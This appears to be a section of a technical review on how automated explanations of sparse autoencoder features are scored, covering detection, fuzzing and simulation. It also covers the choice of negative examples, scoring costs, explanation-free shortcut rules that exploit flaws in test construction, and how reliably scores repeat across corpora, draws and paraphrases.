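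Embedding scores can be too low for explanations that concern grammar rather than subject matter. One feature's explanation mentioned logical operators and conjunctions, and a simulator using it correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. The explanation had a simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score of 0.43, because a sentence about costs does not resemble a description of conjunctions.

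### How the choice of negatives can reverse a ranking

The "stop" feature shows how much these scores depend on the inactive passages. Suppose a detection test has 100 active passages, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and 100 inactive ones. A scorer that applies the explanation "the word *stop*" literally accepts all 100 active passages, but it also accepts every inactive passage that contains "stop". With the explanation "*stop* after *don't*", it accepts only 60 active passages and no inactive ones.

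| Inactive passages that contain "stop" | Balanced accuracy of "the word *stop*" | Balanced accuracy of "*stop* after *don't*" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The broad explanation scores higher as long as fewer than 40 of the 100 negatives contain the word "stop". If a researcher picks negatives at random, the broad explanation will almost always score higher. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, the chance that any of 100 passages of 32 tokens contains it is only about 27%.

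An explanation can have high balanced accuracy but very low precision in ordinary text. If the feature is active in one passage in 1,000 and 1% of inactive passages contain "stop", the broad explanation has a balanced accuracy of 0.995, but only about one in eleven of the passages that match it would activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in a particular context. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applied detection and fuzzing to features tied to a single language. Median accuracies were 0.75 and 0.76, close to those Paulo and colleagues reported. Average precision was 0.85 but average recall was only 0.64, so the scorer missed about a third of the active examples while making relatively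 few false alarms. It might have made more false alarms if the inactive examples had been more similar to the active ones.

One remedy is to choose inactive passages that resemble active ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that explanations tend to be too broad and that inactive passages chosen for their similarity expose the errors more effectively. EleutherAI's scoring library, delphi, now has an option that, according to its documentation, uses embeddings to find inactive passages close in meaning to the active ones. With this option on, the explainer is also given some inactive passages, which should make it less likely to write descriptions that fit both.

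Another remedy is to take negatives from passages that activate a similar feature, meaning one with almost the same direction in the SAE. EleutherAI tried this in 2024, using the strongest passages of each feature's ten nearest neighbours. Balanced accuracy fell from above 0.8 to about chance. This drop probably exaggerates the problem, because similar features are often active on the same passages and EleutherAI had not removed passages that activated both.

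*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses only negatives on which the feature itself is inactive, and the drop is smaller but still large. For randomly chosen features of a standard SAE on Gemma 2 9B, detection AUROC fell from 0.833 with random negatives to 0.675 with passages that activated a similar feature.

Harder negatives can also change which SAE scores higher. The same paper compares standard SAEs with a variant that handles the main direction of variation in the activations separately. It scored the 100 GPT-2 features whose removal did the most damage to the model. With Mistral writing the explanations and Qwen scoring them, the variant led by 0.715 to 0.665 on random negatives but trailed by 0.619 to 0.629 on harder ones. The second difference is tiny, and the variant stayed well ahead when the two models swapped roles. It is therefore safer to conclude that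 one apparent advantage disappeared than that the standard SAE was better.

A high detection score cannot show that an explanation picks out one particular feature, as McCann (2026) points out in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. Two features with the same explanation get the same score if they are active on the same test passages. In one set of 722 features, people used only 235 different labels, and they gave 101 features the label "plural nouns".

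McCann proposes testing explanations on pairs of passages. In each pair, one passage activates the explained feature but not a similar feature, and the other activates the similar feature but not the explained one. Given the explanation, the scorer should judge the first passage more likely to activate the explained feature. The explanation "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 if both features respond to plural nouns. McCann did not try the method with a language model as scorer, and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as a single detection score.

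The right choice of negatives depends on the purpose of the test. Distinguishing a feature from its neighbours requires harder negatives, such as a set in which half the inactive passages contain "stop". That set is very different from ordinary text, and a researcher who wants to find active passages in a large collection may care more about performance on ordinary text. Scores are only comparable when the negatives come from the same source.

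### What a gap between the two scores reveals

An explanation can name the right tokens but leave out the context in which the feature activates on them. Paulo and colleagues expect such an explanation to do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common.

Random marks do little to test whether an explanation gets the context right, even when the inactive passages contain the relevant word. The broad explanation of the "stop" feature has a detection score of 0.75 in the test where 50 inactive passages contain "stop". The same passages could form a fuzzing test, with "stop" marked in each active passage and one randomly chosen token marked in each inactive passage of 32 tokens. The random mark would land on "stop" in only one or two of the 50 inactive passages. The scorer would reject nearly all the others because the marked token is not "stop", and the fuzzing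 score would be about 0.99.

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature with a fuzzing score of 0.9 but a detection score of 0.43, which is worse than chance. It is active on words such as "is" in sentences like "This is needed because Magento...". The explanation described verbs that connect a subject to further details, often in a formal tone. When "is needed" was marked, the scorer matched it to this description and accepted the passage. Without the marks, it rejected similar active passages and accepted inactive ones that seemed to fit the description. Linking verbs occur in most English text, so the explanation barely helped the scorer decide which passages activated the feature.

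A higher score on detection than on fuzzing suggests that an explanation conveys the subject of the active passages but not which tokens matter. Detection does not penalise this, since the scorer can correctly identify an active passage on the basis of the wrong word. The explanation "text about cooking" might do well on detection even if the feature is active only on units of measurement in recipes.

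Detection and fuzzing scores can also differ because the scorer finds one of the tasks difficult. In EleutherAI's 2024 experiments, where scorers could not recognise wrong marks in active passages, the two scores were uncorrelated for explanations written from randomly sampled passages. The correlation was 0.73 in the 2025 study, but that study also used a different subject model, so the change in negatives may not be the only reason for the increase.

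### Agreement with simulation

Paulo and colleagues computed five scores for the same 800 explanations of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. The Spearman correlations were as follows.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.73 | | | |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | | |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

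Fuzzing has the highest correlation with simulation because both concern individual tokens. Most SAE activations are zero, so a simulator mainly has to find the tokens with nonzero activations. The task in fuzzing is to decide whether tokens that are already marked are among them. Detection, embedding and surprisal scores concern whole passages, and they correlate more with one another than with simulation. Fuzzing also had the highest correlation with human ratings in the same study.

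Fuzzing and simulation are similar, but an explanation can score well on one and poorly on the other. One explanation described web addresses containing query parameters, the part of an address that passes data to a site. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The explanation was enough for the scorer to accept marked web addresses and reject other marked text in fuzzing. But it did not specify which pieces of the address activated the feature, which the scorer had to predict in simulation.

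Some of the disagreement also comes from the simulator's mistakes. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator on a smaller set of 100 features, the correlation of simulation scores with fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and with detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38. EleutherAI had earlier reported a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. It treated this as a sanity check because it did not regard simulation as the true measure of an explanation's quality.

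### What each score costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at the prices of the time.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
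| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as the fast form of simulation and about a thirtieth as much as the slow, token-by-token form. The second comparison applies to researchers using a commercial model that does not provide log-probabilities for the prompt. At these prices, using Llama 70B to score the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would have cost about $71,000 with detection and $2.2 million with slow simulation.

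The difference in cost may be even larger than these ratios. Claude and Llama 70B gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude was better at simulation. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the cost of detection and fuzzing on Llama with the cost of simulation on Claude. By that comparison, even the fast form of simulation is about 50 times more expensive. Embedding scores were the cheapest, at about $50 per 100,000 features.

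Detection and fuzzing were also faster than simulation. In EleutherAI's 2024 measurements on a single graphics processor, each took 4.3 seconds to score five passages, compared with 74 seconds for simulation. Part of that difference came from software that forced the simulator to write its answers in a fixed format.

### Explanations from the strongest passages and from the whole range

Because these scores take less compute, it became practical to test how the choice of passages shown to the explainer affects its descriptions. Bills and colleagues had shown it the passages that activated the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared that approach with choosing active passages at random and with sampling them evenly across the range of activation strengths.

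| Passages shown to the explainer | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score | Median embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Evenly across the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The small differences in the medians for fuzzing and detection hide two opposite effects. Explanations written from the strongest passages were more specific, and scorers using them were better at rejecting inactive text, but their accuracy on active passages fell more steeply as the activations got weaker. A test that used only the strongest active passages would not have shown this drop.

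An explanation based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly can miss other text that activates it. For one feature, such an explanation described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. An explanation based on passages from the whole range of activation also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television series. This broader explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one.

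For another feature, the weaker passages obscured the pattern. When the explainer saw the strongest passages, it described food and leftovers, and its explanation scored 0.89 on both tests. When it saw passages from the whole range, it wrote a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection.

Explanations written from passages across the whole range had higher medians, but they may not be better for every purpose. The test also drew its active passages evenly from the whole range, and EleutherAI had noted that scores should rise when the explainer's examples match the test's. Embedding scores were higher for explanations written from the strongest passages, and a researcher who mainly wants to know what a feature responds to most strongly might reasonably prefer those.

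### The effect of a smaller scorer

Paulo and colleagues also gave the same explanations to scorers of different sizes. With Llama 70B, the median scores were 0.76 for fuzzing, 0.74 for detection and 0.29 for simulation. With Llama 8B, they fell to 0.70, 0.70 and 0.26.

With the larger scorer and Llama 8B writing the explanations, the medians for fuzzing and detection were also both 0.70, so a weaker explainer lowered both scores as much as a weaker scorer did. The smaller scorer lowered the scores by at least as much as they differed between two SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. The SAE with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing and 0.04 higher on detection than the one with 16,000.

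EleutherAI found in 2024 that scores from models of different sizes correlate, and suggested that researchers could estimate a curve to convert one model's scores into another's. Such a curve could correct a general tendency to score lower, but not a smaller model's failure to understand particular explanations, because that failure would lower some features' scores more than others'.

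## Scores earned from the test items without reading the explanation

A feature score is evidence about an explanation only if the scorer needed the explanation to do well. School tests can fail to meet a similar requirement. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* reported that college students scored well above chance on reading questions from the SAT, the American admissions test, without seeing the passages.

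Chen looked for the same weakness in feature scoring, using what Chen calls explanation-free rules. These rules produce answers from the positions of tokens, the marks on them and the passage each token belongs to, without using the explanation or the words of the text. They therefore use less information than the lookup table that Bills and colleagues used as a baseline, which also needs no explanation but stores a neuron's average activation for each token.

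Chen applied these rules to items from four public systems: Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, EleutherAI's delphi library, OpenAI's simulation data and SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. The items from all but SAEBench contained a cue that a rule could use. Studies that vary a scoring system's settings, such as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, cannot reveal a cue that is present in every setting.

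### The number of marked tokens

A typical stored fuzzing run for GPT-2 small has 20 active passages and five inactive ones, each 17 tokens long. Every inactive passage in a run has the same number of highlighted tokens, which is the average number of active tokens per active passage, rounded up. Active passages usually have fewer highlighted tokens than this, although Neuronpedia describes the inactive passages as having random tokens highlighted "with the same proportion" as the active ones.

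A rule can therefore accept every passage whose number of marks differs from n. Chen supplied the rule with n and tested it on 1,001 runs covering 500 randomly chosen features. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the same runs. The rule never accepts an inactive passage, and it rejects only the active passages that have n marks, about 6% of them. In one run, every inactive passage has two marks and every active passage has one, so the rule gets all 25 right.

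A real scorer does not know n, so this comparison favours the rule. Chen also tried two rules that use only the visible marks. One accepts a passage if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. The other accepts a passage if its marks form a single unbroken span, since random marks tend to be scattered.

| Balanced accuracy | GPT-2 small, first 500 features | GPT-2 small, 500 further features | Gemma 2 2B, 12 features |
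|---|---|---|---|
| Count differs from n | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Marks form one span | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| Language-model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

Chen devised these two rules after seeing the first set of results, which tends to make a rule look better than it is. But the rules did almost as well on the 500 further features, in a test whose analysis Chen had fixed in advance. The 27 runs on Gemma were too few to tell whether either rule beats the scorers.

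The positions of the marks also help distinguish active from inactive passages. The program resets its random number generator before marking inactive passages, so within a run the marks fall on the same positions each time. These positions seldom include the centre token, which is almost always marked in active passages. A rule that accepts a passage if its ninth token is marked scores 0.979. The current version of delphi has a similar flaw. In Chen's reconstruction, every inactive passage has a mark at one fixed position, but only 4.3% of active passages do. A rule based on that position scores 0.978.

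Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen checked the reconstructed ones by running a fixed version of the scoring program, with the language model disconnected, on all 2,030 stored runs in the study. The program's marks matched the reconstructed marks on every item, and it put the items in the same order as Neuronpedia's stored runs. Nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version of the program Neuronpedia was using at the time.

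Even if correctly and wrongly marked passages have the same average number of marks, as in EleutherAI's 2024 fuzzing test, a scorer could still tell them apart by counting marks. Suppose half of the correctly marked passages have one mark and half have three. The average is two, so every wrongly marked passage has two marks, and a rule that rejects passages with two marks is always right.

The whole distribution of marks has to match between active and inactive passages to prevent any rule based on marks from beating chance. Balanced accuracy depends only on the gap between the shares of active and inactive passages that a rule accepts, so the best rule based on marks accepts exactly those patterns of marks that are more common in active passages. Its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + D), where D is half the sum, over all patterns, of the absolute difference between the pattern's share of active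 passages and its share of inactive ones. D ranges from 0, when every pattern is equally common in both kinds of passage, to 1, when they share no pattern and the rule is perfect.

### A peak in the middle of the passage

Neuronpedia cuts its stored GPT-2 passages so that the strongest activation falls in the middle. In Chen's sample, 91.3% of the active passages peak on the ninth of their 17 tokens. Predicting 1 on the centre token and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

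A rule that predicts activity only at the centre token of every passage can score well without the explanation. Suppose an idealised test set of 425 tokens has 20 passages with a single active token in the centre, all equally strong, and five passages with no activity. The rule finds all 20 active tokens and wrongly marks five others, for a correlation of 0.89. It scores lower on real features because their peaks vary in strength and other tokens are often active too.

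Neuronpedia stores no simulation scores for these features, so Chen ran two simulators on the passages for 49 of them. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted the same way as OpenAI's fast simulator, scored 0.386. Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of generating text, scored 0.478. Both simulators scored well below the centre rule, even though they had the explanation.

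This cue depends on how a program cuts its passages. In the stored Gemma runs, the peak can be anywhere in a 127-token passage, and the centre rule's correlation is 0.003. Delphi's default settings do not centre the peak either.

### Credit for finding the right passage

The third cue comes from mixing the most active passages with random ones, as in the top-and-random score. A simulator can score fairly well on this mix by recognising which passages are active, even if it cannot identify the tokens responsible. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) raised this concern and recomputed its scores on random passages alone. The scores fell significantly, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives. However, small random samples tend to underestimate the true correlation.

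Chen separates the two kinds of success by splitting the pooled correlation. Write each token's activation as a = m + w, where m is the mean activation of its passage and w is the token's difference from that mean. Write each prediction in the same way, as p = m′ + w′. If ā and p̄ are the means over all tokens, the top line of the correlation formula is

Σ (m − ā + w)(m′ − p̄ + w′).

Multiplying out the brackets gives four sums. Two of them combine a passage mean with a token difference, such as Σ (m − ā)w′. Within a passage, m − ā is the same for every token and the w′ values add up to zero, so both of these sums vanish. That leaves

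Σ (m − ā)(m′ − p̄) + Σ w·w′.

The first sum compares passages with each other, and the second compares tokens within the same passage. The sums of squares in the bottom line of the formula split in the same way. Let ηₐ² be the share of the activations' sum of squares that comes from differences between passages, and ηₚ² the same share for the predictions. Then

r = r_b·ηₐ·ηₚ + r_w·√(1 − ηₐ²)·√(1 − ηₚ²),

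where r_b is the correlation between the passage means, weighted by passage length, and r_w is the correlation between the token differences.

Consider the "stop" feature and two short passages. The simulator correctly picks the first passage but divides its prediction between "don't" and "stop".

| | please | don't | stop | now | the | weather | is | nice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
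| Prediction | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The passage means are 2 and 0 in both rows, and the overall mean is 1, so the between-passage sum is 8. The within-passage sum is 16. The sums of squares are 56 and 24, so the correlation is 24 / √(56 × 24), or about 0.65. One third of the correlation comes from picking the right passage.

If a predictor gives every token in a passage the same value, its ηₚ is 1 and the second part of the formula is zero. Its score then cannot exceed ηₐ, and equals ηₐ if the predictor gives each passage its true mean. In the example, ηₐ² is 8/56, so predicting 2 throughout the first passage and 0 throughout the second scores 0.38.

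Chen computed this limit for 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, using OpenAI's original test passages. It averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations of the same neurons averaged 0.160. No scorer could use this predictor, because it requires the true activations. But OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most active passages first, and predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere scores 0.227. That is higher than GPT-4's score on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it cannot have benefited from it.

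A scorer may find the right passage by using an explanation that names the passage's subject, in which case it deserves the credit. But a pooled score does not show how much of the credit was earned this way. Jev averaged 0.197 on the 400 neurons with GPT-4's explanations, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead comes from differences between passages and only 0.010 from tokens within them. Jev had no lead in rank correlation.

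### An available cue is not always a used one

Research on natural language inference shows why a shortcut's success does not prove that a model uses it. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Models that see only the hypothesis do much better than chance, because the people who wrote the hypotheses left clues to the answer in their wording.

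Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models given both the premise and the hypothesis relied on clues in the hypothesis alone. On a standard dataset, a model given only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for one given both. They then selected examples that a simple model could answer and rewrote the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the correct answer changed. A model relying only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old answer.

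The model that saw both sentences gave the new answer at least 76% of the time for five of the six possible changes, but only 42% of the time for the sixth, from "leaves it open" to "implies". Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that tests with part of the input missing are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model given the whole input might be ignoring that part but do not prove that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on clues in part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

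A prompted scorer has less opportunity to learn a shortcut than these models did, because nobody trains it on labelled test items. Chen trained a small network to predict which tokens were active in Neuronpedia's centred passages. It scored 0.526 on new features, and the same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, which is 83% as high.

To test whether the stored scorers used the marks, Chen compared active passages from the same run. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted passages with an unmarked centre token 24 percentage points less often than those with a marked one. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was about 4 points, which could be chance. Passages with an off-centre peak may be harder to judge, but Llama judged the same passages, so difficulty would explain Gemini's larger difference only if it affected Gemini much more. Neither model was less likely to accept active passages that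 had the telltale n marks.

Another check is to give the scorer the wrong explanation. The marks and passages stay the same, so a scorer that relied only on them would keep its score. With random explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.51, close to chance. This rules out a scorer that ignores the explanation. But a scorer could still rely partly on the marks when the explanation seems plausible and reject every passage when the explanation fits none of them, which also gives a score of 0.5.

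Chen's experiment with matched marks closes most of that gap. In each of the 500 GPT-2 runs, Chen gave every inactive passage the marks of an active passage of the same length and kept the explanations, texts and order the same. The rules based on the centre mark and the number of marks fell to 0.494 and 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B's score of 0.861 changed by −0.001, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.003, so Llama did not depend on the difference in marks to sort these passages.

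The result for Llama may not hold for other scorers. Google had withdrawn Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that seemed sensitive to the centre mark, so Chen used Gemma 3 27B instead. Gemma's score rose by 0.028 when the cues were removed, although losing a useful cue should have lowered it. This result is less certain because the program could not read the format of about a quarter of Gemma's responses.

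### Levels and rankings

A cue that raises scores might raise them all by about the same amount and leave the order of features unchanged. To test this, Chen had Jev score the same 49 features on Neuronpedia's centred passages and on new passages cut at random positions. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.732. The scores on centred passages correlated less strongly with those of the centre rule, at 0.512. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, the cue was present but had not been shown to reorder the features.

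This test may not be able to detect reordering. Chen tried to check whether it could by planting a centre cue in the new passages. The cue raised Jev's scores but hardly changed the ranking, and the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials in which half the features had the cue. Because there was little reordering to detect, the trials do not show whether the test can detect it.

Jev's average score was higher on the centred passages, 0.478 compared with 0.331, but centring does not seem to be the reason. Chen cut text around the same activations in four ways, with the peak either centred or at a random position and the passage either 17 or 64 tokens long. Short passages scored 0.084 higher than long ones, while centring lowered the scores by 0.006.

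Comparisons of one dictionary with another, or of one explainer with another, have been tested less. Paulo and colleagues reported that the larger of two SAEs on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing. The rule that counts marks scores 0.028 lower on the larger SAE, so a scorer that followed this rule would make the published gap smaller. When Chen scored the two SAEs again with Llama, matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. But Llama did not reproduce the published result, and gave the smaller SAE a slightly higher score with either kind of marks. In a comparison of two explainers, GPT-4o mini's explanations scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 0.098 on the centred passages and 0.062 on the new ones, though the second difference could be due to chance.

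### Passages without the position cue

Cutting passages at random positions removes the position cue. For each of the 49 features, Chen took five 64-token passages in which the active token could fall anywhere, and added five random passages. The centre rule's correlation fell to 0.003, and guessing the same position for every feature gave at most 0.015, whichever position was used.

On these passages, Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with another feature's explanation. The real explanation scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from distinguishing tokens within passages and 0.045 from distinguishing between passages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real explanation and 0.019 with a shuffled one. Both simulators therefore used the explanations to find active tokens.

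Jev's score was also higher than 0.166, the score a predictor could reach by knowing each passage's true mean, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests Chen ran. These results come from a single SAE on GPT-2 small. Jev's developer has not disclosed how Jev works or what data it was trained on.

Attempts to remove a cue can also just move it. Chen first tried joining four of the centred passages into one longer text. Each peak stayed in the middle of its own passage, though no longer in the middle of the whole text. A rule that predicted activity at those four points scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476.

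Researchers who cut new passages also have to recompute the activations correctly. GPT-2's input normally begins with a special token that marks the start of a text. Without it, the first ordinary token produced an abnormally large internal state and accounted for a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation. Including the special token raised the median correlation between the recomputed activations and Neuronpedia's from 0.082 to 0.978.

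### What to report with a score

Chen recommends four changes to how researchers test explanations:

- Give inactive passages marks that follow the same distribution as those in active passages.
- Cut passages at random positions, and include the starting token when computing activations.
- Report the within-passage part of a simulation score.
- Report the score of the best explanation-free rule on the same items.

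Chen would count a score as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than the best rule's score and the scorer does no better than that rule when given a shuffled explanation. The rules take almost no compute because they don't need a language model. A shuffled control takes about as much compute as the original scoring, but a sample of features may be enough to estimate its average.

A low score with a shuffled explanation shows that this particular scorer uses the explanation. The same test items may still reward a scorer that ignores it, and a high score for the best rule shows that they do. Oikarinen and colleagues proposed related checks, in which the researcher drastically changes the labels for which inputs contain a concept and sees whether the score changes. Scores on many common measures did not change.

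Chen's standard can reject good evidence when the test items are badly built. If counting marks scores 0.969, a careful scorer with an excellent explanation could reach 0.95 and still fail. Llama's results suggest that this does happen. Its original score failed the standard even though it did not depend on the marks, as shown by its nearly identical score without them. Rebuilding the items is better than discarding the scores.

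The standard also depends on which rules a researcher tries. When delphi centres its passages, the rule based on one fixed position stops working, but Chen found another position that gives a score of 0.994. A researcher who had tested only the first rule would have concluded that the marks were harmless. Matching the distribution of marks makes this search unnecessary, because every rule that uses only the marks then scores at chance.

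## How far scores repeat, and what they miss about a feature

Even after the cues are removed from test items, a feature's score may change with a new sample of passages or a reworded explanation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben and colleagues measured how large these differences are. They tested only reliability, and a score that comes out the same every time may still measure the wrong thing.

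### Scoring the same features again

Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the scoring procedure at a time:

- **Corpus.** They scored the same features on the Pile (a mixed text collection that was also the SAEs' training data), on C4 (cleaned web text), on Wikipedia and on computer code.
- **Draw.** Five times, they picked ten passages at random from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly, and had a new explanation written each time.
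- **Explainer.** They compared explanations by Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase.** They had each explanation reworded in three ways.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The study included simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity comes from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for evaluating feature descriptions. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the explanation, and purity is high if the passages that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that express the concept.

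The main statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Within-feature variance measures how much repeated scores of the same feature differ. Van der Ben and colleagues treat an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of at least 0.75 as good and one below 0.5 as poor.

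Suppose three features score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in one run and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in the next. The average falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but the features keep their order and the estimated ICC is 0.88. If the second run instead gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average stays at 0.6 but the order reverses, and the estimate is −1. The estimate can be negative, even though a true share of variance cannot, because the calculation subtracts the differences between features that noise alone would produce. An estimate near zero, whether positive or negative, means the data show no stable differences between features.

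In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

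Simulation scores were consistent when only the wording of the explanation changed, but not at all consistent across draws of passages. One Pythia feature received almost the same explanation in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. The explanations barely differed, so the passages probably caused most of the variation. Researchers therefore cannot detect this problem simply by checking whether the explanations are similar.

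The instability found in simulation scores may not apply to every form of simulation. The paper describes a prediction for every token, but its printed prompt calls for one number per passage. A correlation over only ten such numbers is very noisy, with a standard error of about a third when the true correlation is near zero. If the program followed the printed prompt, the instability is weaker evidence about simulators that predict hundreds of tokens.

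Detection was the most stable score overall, though its ICC was still poor across draws and corpora. Fuzzing had ICCs of only 0.24 and 0.27 across paraphrases, which change neither the passages nor the intended meaning. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on fuzzing alone. However, their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues reported a median of 0.76. Scores this close to chance contain little signal that could repeat, so the result is stronger evidence against this version of fuzzing than against versions with easier negative examples.

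### Steady averages and changing rankings

Across the five draws on Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the scores of individual features varied much more. With ten active and ten inactive passages, one changed answer moves a feature's score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features, so a single passage can reverse the ranking of two features. Most of these changes cancel out over the 239 features in this experiment, and the standard error of the average is below 0.005.

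Van der Ben and colleagues measured the effect on rankings by comparing the ten highest-scoring features in different runs. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They divided this index by its value for random lists and called the result lift, so a lift of 1 means the lists overlap as much as random lists would. Two random lists of ten from 239 features share 0.4 features on average.

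Across draws of passages on Pythia, the lift was 0.8 for simulation and 2.1 for detection, both of which correspond to less than one shared feature out of ten. Across paraphrases, the lift for detection was 43, or about nine shared features out of ten. A researcher who picked the ten best-explained features for closer study would keep nearly all of them after rewording the explanations, but hardly any after drawing new passages.

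The averages are not always steady, either. These are the average simulation scores for the five draws:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The averages rise and fall together in two models that share no features, which independent noise in each feature would not produce. Something shared by all features in a draw probably moved the scores, such as the positions the random number generator picked from each list of 100 passages. A shared shift counts as variance within features, so it lowers the ICC even if the ranking stays the same. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, the ICC on Pythia could not have been much higher than 0.56 even if every feature had kept its rank. But the lift, which shared shifts do not affect, was also at chance,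 so the ranking itself did not repeat.

### Scoring choices compared with SAE design

Researchers often use these scores to decide which kind of SAE is better. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared the variance from their four scoring choices with the variance from the design of the SAE. They tested three designs, which differ in how they keep most features inactive.

The four choices together accounted for more of the variance than SAE design did, for every score on both models. In the paper's appendix, the draw accounts for 50% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, the corpus for 38% and SAE design for 2%. The main text gives 59% for the draw. Design's largest share was 15%, for detection scores on Apertus, where one design averaged 0.70 and the other two 0.62.

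The differences between SAE designs also depended on the scoring method. On Pythia, a standard SAE averaged 0.76 on simulation and a Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.60, but the two were almost equal on fuzzing.

These percentages add up to 100 without counting stable differences between features, so they only show how large the five sources are relative to one another. Comparisons of SAEs can still be sound, because random changes in individual features largely cancel out in an average, and a researcher can use the same corpus, explainer and sampling procedure for each SAE. Comparisons between papers are riskier, because all of these choices may differ along with the SAE.

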